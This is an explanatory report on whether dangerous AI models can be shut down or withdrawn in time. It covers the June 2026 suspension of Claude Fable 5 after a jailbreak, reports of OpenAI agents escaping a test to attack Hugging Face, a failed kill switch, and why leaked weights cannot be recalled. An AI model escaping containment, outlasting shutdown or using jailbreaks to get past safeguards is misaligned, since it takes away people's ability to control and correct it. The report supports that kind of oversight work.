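# Can a Dangerous AI System Be Shut Down or Withdrawn in Time?

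## What does it mean to withdraw an AI system?

To withdraw an AI system is to end all access to it, temporarily or permanently. Companies mostly do this because old systems cost money to keep running. The harder case is a system that turns out to be dangerous, for example by helping attackers break into computer networks, giving somebody a missing step in making a biological weapon, or taking damaging actions itself. In June 2026, the American developer Anthropic withdrew its new model Claude Fable 5 from every user because of a US government order, three days after the public release. A month later, a member of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

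In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt machines from escalators to chemical plants, Perez (2026) objects to terms like "kill switch" because they present stopping as a single moment when a machine goes from running to not running. With AI, people use the same few words for several different acts, some of which leave the dangerous system intact.

### Models, weights and agents

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train it, rather than writing its rules by hand, by adjusting an enormous set of numbers using data until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these numbers, called weights, as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. In practice the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

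An AI system is the model plus everything around it: the interface, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, the databases it consults, and the filters on inputs and outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the model's weights, which are learned parameters and usually stay fixed once the model is in service, from components such as instructions and databases, which are not learned parameters and so belong to the system. A developer can therefore change a system substantially in an afternoon without changing the weights, and can withdraw the system from the public while keeping the weights in storage.

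Running an AI model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised processors that do the arithmetic), while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. Serving millions of customers takes many more, but one person with a harmful purpose doesn't need that capacity. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

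A chat model returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. The two differ less in the model than in what surrounds it. As Perez explains, a model told to send an email only outputs a request. A second, conventional program holds the password to the email account and sends the message.

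An agent's program is conventional software, so an operator can revoke its password or close its account whatever text the model produces. But there are at least two things to stop, the program and the model, and they often run on machines that belong to different firms. Perez counts six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. If the model stops answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may retry or use another. Halting the agent also doesn't undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed.

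A model's surroundings also affect how dangerous it is. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a base model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once someone embeds it in a loop with tools and a lasting memory, even though its weights stay the same.

### Who holds a copy

How much a withdrawal can achieve depends first of all on who has the weights, and there are three situations to keep apart.

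In the simplest case, only the developer hosts the model. People use it by sending requests over the internet to machines the developer controls, and they never receive a copy of the model. The developer can therefore cut off access at any time.

Often, though, cloud companies sell access to the same model from their own machines. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon's Bedrock service, explains that after a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it into special accounts, one for each developer in each region. Amazon owns and operates those accounts, and the developer has no access to them, so it has to go through Amazon to stop those copies. The developer also can't see the logs, or what customers asked and what the model answered, so it may miss a pattern of misuse there even though it knows the model best. The model still counts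 as hosted, since users reach it only through machines that the developer or its partner controls, but shutting it down everywhere now requires both companies to act.

In the third situation, other people hold the weights, either because the developer published them, making the model open-weight, or because somebody leaked or stole them. Anyone with the weights can run the model and make derivatives, which are new models produced by further training, merging or compressing the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early handbook for responding to dangerous models after release, excludes such models because nobody could enforce most of its measures against them. Barnett allows that the authorities might still step in when only a limited group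 has the weights, though it would be extremely hard to verify that no one in the group had passed on a copy.

A model can move from the first situation to the third in one night, through one theft. Nothing moves it back.

### Five acts behind the words "shut down"

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron (an invented example) that happens to be very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water utilities.

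If the company's testers notice this before launch, the company can decide never to release Heron. The public never gets access, so there is nothing to take back, and the company can change its mind later. But it still has the weights and the many copies left over from training, and its staff can keep using the model. An unreleased model can still do harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability got out onto the open internet, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

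Now suppose the testers miss the problem. Heron goes on sale, and three weeks later a user publishes a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Users can now get Heron to write working attacks on water utilities. The company suspends Heron, which means it ends access but keeps the weights and intends to restore access later. Customers' requests then fail or go to a fallback model, which stands in for Heron. Customers' agents lose the model too, although an agent's program may keep running on the customer's server. Users still have any attack code they saved. The company's own engineers may also still be using Heron, because cutting off users and halting the model are separate operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to have two distinct capabilities, one to stop inference (running the model to produce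 outputs) and one to terminate user access. Much of the appeal of suspension is that it is the easiest withdrawal to undo.

The company could also roll Heron back to last year's version, which removes any abilities that only the new version has. The service keeps running, and customers may hardly notice. The new weights stay in storage, so the company can switch back to them later. But a rollback only helps if the danger is new. If the same jailbreak works on last year's version, the company is still running a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for cases in which a developer must withdraw earlier versions too.

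A shutdown goes further than either. The company stops every running copy that it controls, including those its engineers use to write code and those running in internal experiments. Perez notes that a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, defined "full shutdown" to cover any training in progress, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. Copies on a cloud partner's machines stop only if the partner acts as well, and stolen copies keep running. Cutting the power abruptly can also destroy logs that investigators would need. Even after a complete shutdown, the company still has the model's weights and can restart it by loading them onto a few processors, so the shutdown lasts only as long as the people with the weights want it to. Perhaps for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues list a moratorium as a separate measure, which keeps the model out of service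 until an independent review approves its return.

Deletion is the only form of withdrawal meant to be final. Once the company destroys Heron's weights, nobody can restart the model from them. If the company kept its data and training code, it could make a similar model, but at the full cost of training. Even if it deletes every copy of the weights, it may be unable to convince anyone that it has. Ordinary training runs many instances of the weights on different hardware and saves many intermediate versions, and the company would have to find them all. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs would not be sufficient proof, because someone could still extract weights from the hardware itself, and the developer could do so more easily than any outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

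Deletion, unlike the other acts, also destroys evidence. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to preserve weights and operating records so that investigators could work out what happened, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Developers also have their own reasons to keep old weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make old models available again. Under that commitment, it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 without deleting it. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy that names removal from the market, or deletion of the model and its components, as a last resort.

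### Before the harm or after it

A withdrawal is pre-emptive when people order it on evidence of danger, before the harm they fear has happened, even if the system has already been released. If the company suspends Heron on the day the jailbreak appears, before any utility is attacked, the suspension is pre-emptive. The same technical steps taken after an intruder has shut off a town's water would come too late to be pre-emptive for that town, but perhaps early enough for the next. Whether a withdrawal came "in time" therefore depends on which harm is being considered.

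O'Brien and colleagues describe two ways a company might discover a danger only after release. Testers can miss it, or it may not exist yet when they look, because users later find new ways of getting more out of the same model. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company only raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, and home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical for everyone, including saboteurs.

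After an attack, the evidence for withdrawing an AI system is clear, but withdrawal comes too late to prevent that attack. Before an attack, the case for withdrawal rests on a forecast, and a successful withdrawal prevents the attack that would have confirmed it. Perez argues that existing legal institutions cope with withdrawal after an attack, but do much worse with small harms that must be stopped before they add up and catastrophic harms that unfold too fast for a court or agency to assemble a record. Fear of AI systems centres largely on these fast-moving catastrophes, so pre-emptive withdrawal deserves most of the attention.

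### What "feasible" means

To call such a withdrawal feasible is to make four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

Withdrawing an AI system requires somebody with both the technical means and the authority to do it. This is easy when Heron runs on the company's own machines. It is harder when Heron runs on a partner's cloud, because the company has the motive to withdraw it but the partner has the controls.

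The removal must be complete, meaning it must reach every copy that could cause the feared harm. Suppose a thief took Heron's weights a month ago. Even if the company successfully suspends Heron within the hour, the water utilities are about as exposed to that thief as before.

Withdrawal must come in time to prevent harm. A day's delay may not matter much if an attack takes weeks to prepare, but an agent can do its damage in seconds, and then even an hour's delay is too long.

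The benefits of a withdrawal must also outweigh its drawbacks, including any harm it causes. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries an abrupt shutdown could cost lives, because other people's products will depend on the model. The Californian bill would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure before shutting a model down. Withdrawal also does less good if there is a substitute, meaning another available system that can do the dangerous thing just as well. If a rival's model writes the same attacks on water utilities, withdrawing Heron does considerable harm to its customers while giving the utilities very little protection.

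The third and fourth claims are in tension. If Heron's maker waits longer, it can be more certain that the danger is real and that withdrawal is worth its downsides, but an attacker also has more time with the model.

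## How quickly can a developer switch off a model it hosts?

A developer can probably switch off a model within minutes if it only needs to stop public use, but the best-recorded case took hours. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. One customer who was testing Fable 5 every minute could still use it until just before 9:59 pm, about 4 hours and 38 minutes later. In that time the company also had to read the order, decide how to comply and tell its partners, so the figure is a poor guide to how long the engineering takes.

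### How a developer takes a hosted model offline

Every request to a hosted model includes the model's name. Software at the edge of the developer's network reads the name, checks the customer's account and forwards the request to a server with that model's weights loaded. The quickest way to end access is to change this software to reject requests for that model, which leaves the weights and servers unchanged.

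Willison (2026), a software developer who was testing Fable 5 as a customer, published the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute in his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The model replied at 9:57:59 pm. The next attempt, a minute later, returned a 404 error, the web's standard code for something that isn't there, and a message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8. For this one account, the change from working to blocked took a minute at most.

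The developer also has to decide what customers get instead. An error like Willison's breaks any program that relies on the model, unless the programmer planned for it. Redirecting requests to a fallback model keeps the customer's service running, but on a model the customer may never have tested. The State of AI, a minor news site, reported that running sessions ended with errors that night and new requests went to a weaker model. That report is weak evidence, and Willison's log contains no redirect, though Anthropic's apps may have behaved differently from the programming interface he was using.

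A fallback model also needs enough hardware for the extra users, who could otherwise overload it. IsDown (2026), a website that tracks outages, lists raised error rates on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. It lists no cause, and Claude models had similar trouble on each of the previous five days, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Next, engineers stop the servers. Until they do, the weights stay loaded on the GPUs, and anyone who can reach the servers without going through the public interface can still use the model. Engineers would normally let answers in progress finish first, which can take minutes for long answers, but in an emergency they can cut them off.

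An agent's program calls the model by name at each step of its task, so blocking that name should stop the agent at its next step. This matters for Fable 5, which AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* describes as able to work on its own across tasks lasting several days and to delegate parts of them to sub-agents. But if the customer has set the program to switch to a fallback model when the first one fails, the agent continues its half-finished job with a weaker model and the same passwords. This removes the danger if it came from Fable 5's skill, but not if it came from what someone had told the agent to do.

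Cloud partners have to switch off their own copies. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud division telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is marked 1:26 am, which is 9:26 pm Eastern if the site uses universal time, as it appears to. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding products the same day.

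Firms that only pass requests along have less to do, since their customers' requests fail once the developer blocks the model. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), another outage record, includes a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company, that requests for Fable 5 through its service were failing. Netlify posted it at 4:25 am Eastern, more than six hours after Willison's cut-off. The model had presumably been unreachable for most of that time, but nobody had told Netlify's customers why.

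The developer's own use of the model comes last, and it is the hardest part to see from outside.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's later account of the episode. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

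On Thursday evening Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and on Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent himself, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

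Accounts of Friday's events conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

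Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Nolan calls the order the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Experts doubted that the law covers a service people reach over the internet, but Anthropic complied.

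Legally, Americans in the United States could have kept using both models. But export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered non-citizens living there, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can usually tell roughly where a user is from the network connection, and Anthropic already blocked users in China by this or a similar method, but the connection doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic said it cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

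Anthropic posted its status notice at 8:50 pm Eastern that evening, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps at 9:01 pm, and through the programming interface for almost an hour after that. Either Anthropic posted the notice before it cut off access, or the cutoff spread gradually. Willison was one user among very many, and others may have lost access earlier or later.

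The length of the delay depends more on the starting point than on these details. Willison's cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. If the Anthropic source is right about the 1 pm call, the model went offline nearly nine hours after that call and seven and a half hours after the government's deadline. It went offline about a day after Amazon's call. Most of the delay came before there was a legal order, while the company and the officials disagreed about whether the model was dangerous, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part.

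### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic and the government agree on roughly what Amazon's researchers did but disagree about how much it matters. The researchers prompted Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models: five older or smaller Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It reported that all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5, and that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique exposed none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos apart. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order,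 Anthropic had already objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

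Government officials, however, saw Fable 5 as Mythos with safeguards, and Amazon had found a way around some of them. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

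Officials also blamed the company's conduct. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another blamed the company's response to the flaw. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that the government had notice and did not object.

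Anthropic's comparison of models is good evidence on whether Amazon's researchers got anything from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence on what a more determined person might have got by pushing the same method further. On that point the company relies on its testing before release, when the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but either the testers missed Amazon's technique or Anthropic had judged it too minor to block.

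Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let China copy the model by training another on its answers. Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic told Semafor that officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. There was some reason for concern, since Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. If such a copy already existed, taking Fable 5 offline would not have affected it.

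### Getting the models back

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the cut-off. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's cloud the same day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to trusted partners, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

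The model returned with an extra safeguard, a new classifier that Anthropic had trained on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic, which benefits from the endorsement, also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

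The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Even before the order, the company had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and users had complained. Anthropic's defence rests mainly on this safety margin. It argues that the Amazon technique got only a little way into the margin, so the request the classifiers failed to block was one they didn't strictly need to stop.

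Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic reckons the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. The proposal came after the event, from one of the parties to the dispute, but an agreed measure in June might at least have shortened the argument on the Friday.

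### Earlier withdrawals

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By the company's account, the update finished reaching users on April 25, and over the following weekend it became clear that the new version flattered users and went along with their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, as a stopgap. It began the rollback the next day and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

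So a full rollback took several times as long as the Fable 5 suspension, even though OpenAI had no dispute with anyone about whether to do it. This does not mean OpenAI was slow.

OpenAI was moving a huge number of people from one working model to another without interrupting them, while Anthropic ended access and left customers to find a replacement. A rollback also needs an earlier version that people trust, and OpenAI had one that was a few days old.

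Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it down within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and it posted again before the company took it down a second time.

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific writing, on November 15, 2022. Scientists found that it produced confident nonsense in the style of a research paper, and Meta closed the demonstration after two days. But Meta had also published the model's weights, which stayed available to researchers after the demonstration closed.

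### Agents, internal copies and unwilling developers

None of these withdrawals tested whether a developer could stop a model that was actively doing harm. Tay and Galactica embarrassed their makers, the GPT-4o update gave people bad advice, and Anthropic maintained that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. Willison's script sent single greetings, which are about the easiest requests to block. Only Anthropic's customers could have seen whether agents several days into a task stopped cleanly that night or carried on with another model, and The State of AI's remark about broken sessions is almost the only evidence.

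The suspension of Fable 5 also looks more like a withdrawal from customers than a shutdown. Anthropic announced that it had disabled the models for customers and users. The order barred its foreign staff as well, and Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Anthropic did not announce whether its American staff lost access. The model was almost certainly running somewhere during those nineteen days, because the company was comparing it with other models and building a new classifier to safeguard it. This was proper, and the classifier depended on it, but if the model had been dangerous to Anthropic itself, it would still have been switched on.

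Stops inside a company have gone less smoothly. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rouge agents* (2026) counts this as its second such halt in three months. Pausing training is separate from withdrawing a product and can happen without customers noticing. That month, Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported a delay in stopping a single agent on the company's own systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch at the company had failed.

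Two and a half hours is less than Anthropic took to switch off Fable 5, but the comparison is misleading because Fable 5 spent most of the evening of June 12 answering customers' ordinary questions. An agent already loose on the internet can do a great deal in the same time.

All of these companies also wanted to stop, or at least complied once the law required it. Anthropic thought the order of June 12 was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. A developer that resisted, or that was beyond the reach of the government giving the order, could keep its servers running for as long as it liked. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, checking and restricting AI models while they run, and found commercial technology already in use for fifteen of them. But that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. Ansari judged none of the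 twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

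## Can copies outside the developer's control be withdrawn?

A developer can't withdraw a model from a state, criminal or hobbyist who already has its weights. The developer can take down its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, which makes the model harder for some people to find. But in the best-documented attempts to do this, anyone determined to get the weights still could.

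### Why a copy escapes

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model that is good at attacking water utilities, had published the weights instead of selling access. Copies of the file are exact, so one that had been recopied fifty times would write attacks as well as the one on the company's servers. Deleting the company's copy would not stop anyone from using another.

A copy of Heron also runs at home without any contact with the company. By contrast, Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 because every request went through machines that it or its partners controlled. Some ordinary software contacts its maker to check for a valid licence, so the maker can block its use. Weights can't run such a check because they are a table of numbers rather than a program, and whoever has them chooses the program that reads them.

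People then make derivatives, which may be more dangerous than the original. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer tests one file before release, but users may run a different one. Experiments show that a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can undo a model's safety training. If a customer tries this through a service for further training a hosted model, the developer can detect the attempt and revoke the customer's access, but it can do neither when someone retrains downloaded weights.

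Derivatives also have derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traced the ancestry of more than 314,000 models and found that over 5% of the language models were at least five steps from their original model. When a model had descendants, their combined downloads usually exceeded its own, often by a large margin. So if Heron's maker removed only Heron, the models still available would probably account for most of the downloads.

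Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped their family trees. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,500 there on February 28, 2026, and 66,909 after excluding recent, small and almost unnoticed repositories. That is still a lot for a developer to search for relatives of one dangerous model, and it covers only one website.

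### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders send each other pieces of the file, so there is no central server to switch off.

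Users quickly put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and Meta filed takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one user's repository had gone offline after such a request. Meta (2023) sent GitHub another takedown notice on March 20, about two and a half weeks after the leak. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 linked repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed in the same way. But CyberScoop reported that month that LLaMA was easy to download through several torrents, which GitHub had no power to remove.

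Microsoft reacted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later. They had skipped a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a cloud company, was already running it for customers. It kept its version up and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22b*. Microsoft had no evidence that the model was dangerous, so it may not have tried very hard to recover the copies. Still, a developer could hardly react much faster, and the deletion came too late to prevent copying.

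In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Stanford researchers had named it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and that one of them had called for withdrawing models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

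The next day a user called dn6 wrote on Hugging Face that programs with a saved copy would still work and that everyone else could use another repository. The removal broke programs that looked for the model at its old address, which mostly inconvenienced people who hadn't prepared. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archived copy that its uploaders describe as identical to Runway's file. In November 2025, over a year after the removal, the main replacement page on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads.

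The fourth case is a dataset, LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web that developers used to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, took down every version it could reach that day and asked everyone else to delete or clean their copies. It had learned of the report from the press only a day earlier, and complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

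LAION (2024) released a cleaned version on August 30, 2024, more than eight months later. Child-protection organisations had supplied some 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links. LAION compared its list with these and removed 2,236 links. It also gave holders of the old version a way to find and delete the bad entries without seeing them, but it could only urge people to do so.

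LAION's dataset contained links rather than images, so when a website deleted an image, the link stopped working in every copy of the dataset. LAION estimated that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead already. A model developer doesn't have this advantage, because a copy of the weights doesn't depend on anything outside the file.

The cleaned list did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), gave advice on altering and hosting such models, and he was still asking for them to be withdrawn when the cleaned list came out.

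The case also shows why people publish things they can't withdraw. Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public, but public release also made the problem he found harder to remove. LAION argues that outsiders can't check the data behind closed models.

### How long withdrawn material stays in use

Researchers have followed withdrawn datasets for longer than withdrawn models. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers citing any of three collections of photographs of people. Labeled Faces in the Wild was still available. The owners had withdrawn the other two, MS-Celeb-1M (a Microsoft set of celebrity photographs) and DukeMTMC (images from surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus). Duke's researchers had filmed people without their consent, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) records that the dataset was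 taken down on June 2, 2019, after a *Financial Times* report.

People kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises findings that these two sets and Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection, remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside derived datasets, and that researchers used them hundreds of times in published papers months after the withdrawals. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that MS-Celeb-1M was still on Academic Torrents, where people kept downloading it. Labeled Faces in the Wild alone had been used to make at least 20 further datasets, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*.

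Counting papers measures academic use well, because academics say which data they used. It misses companies and governments that don't publish, so the real figures are probably higher. However, the continued use may partly reflect how little anyone did to prevent it. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* lists unclear licences and poor dataset management among the sources of harm, and many researchers may not have known that a dataset they already held had been withdrawn.

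Weak evidence suggests that open use eventually fades. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier study that found 21 GitHub projects using the dataset MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. Its own search in December 2022 found four. Some of the drop may not be real, because the two searches may have used different methods. The later one relied on Google because GitHub's search found nothing useful.

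Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which somebody had deliberately removed the safety training. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, about 2.4 for each original, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. The people who make these models are mostly different from the people who copy them. One account published 192 originals, and others turned them into roughly 1,800 compressed copies.

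10a Labs concludes that removing one original leaves the model available, since copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and on other websites. That seems right, though the counts are rough because an AI model sorted the candidates, the search relied heavily on keywords, and a repository isn't necessarily a distinct set of weights.

In the same data, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, responsible for 11%, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected the data, for reasons the company doesn't give. Hugging Face could quickly take down a large share of the copies by removing the other two. Anyone with the originals could make new ones, so Hugging Face would have to keep removing copies for as long as people wanted the models.

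### What partial removal still achieves

Removing a model from public websites mainly stops people who won't look very hard for it. This is still useful, because many people who misuse a model take whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without safety training, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications per month began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with a single command, matured. The number of available models only jumped several months later. This is a correlation, but it suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available. If so, removing a model from the most convenient service would reduce casual misuse even if the file remained on a dozen other sites.

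In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Its users had used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

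So roughly a tenth of the deleted models came back on one other site. Many more may exist elsewhere, including on private computers, but the average user could no longer find most of the deleted models with a simple search. Civitai had given uploaders a short notice period before the deletions, and volunteers who had already started saving models sped up after the announcement. A developer withdrawing a dangerous model would do better to announce the withdrawal afterwards.

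A repository can also block exact copies automatically by comparing files' digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from their contents. The Zurich researchers had the fingerprints of the deleted Civitai models, so Hugging Face could in principle have checked its files against that list, much as LAION did with its links. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models. Compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint, so this method misses derivatives.

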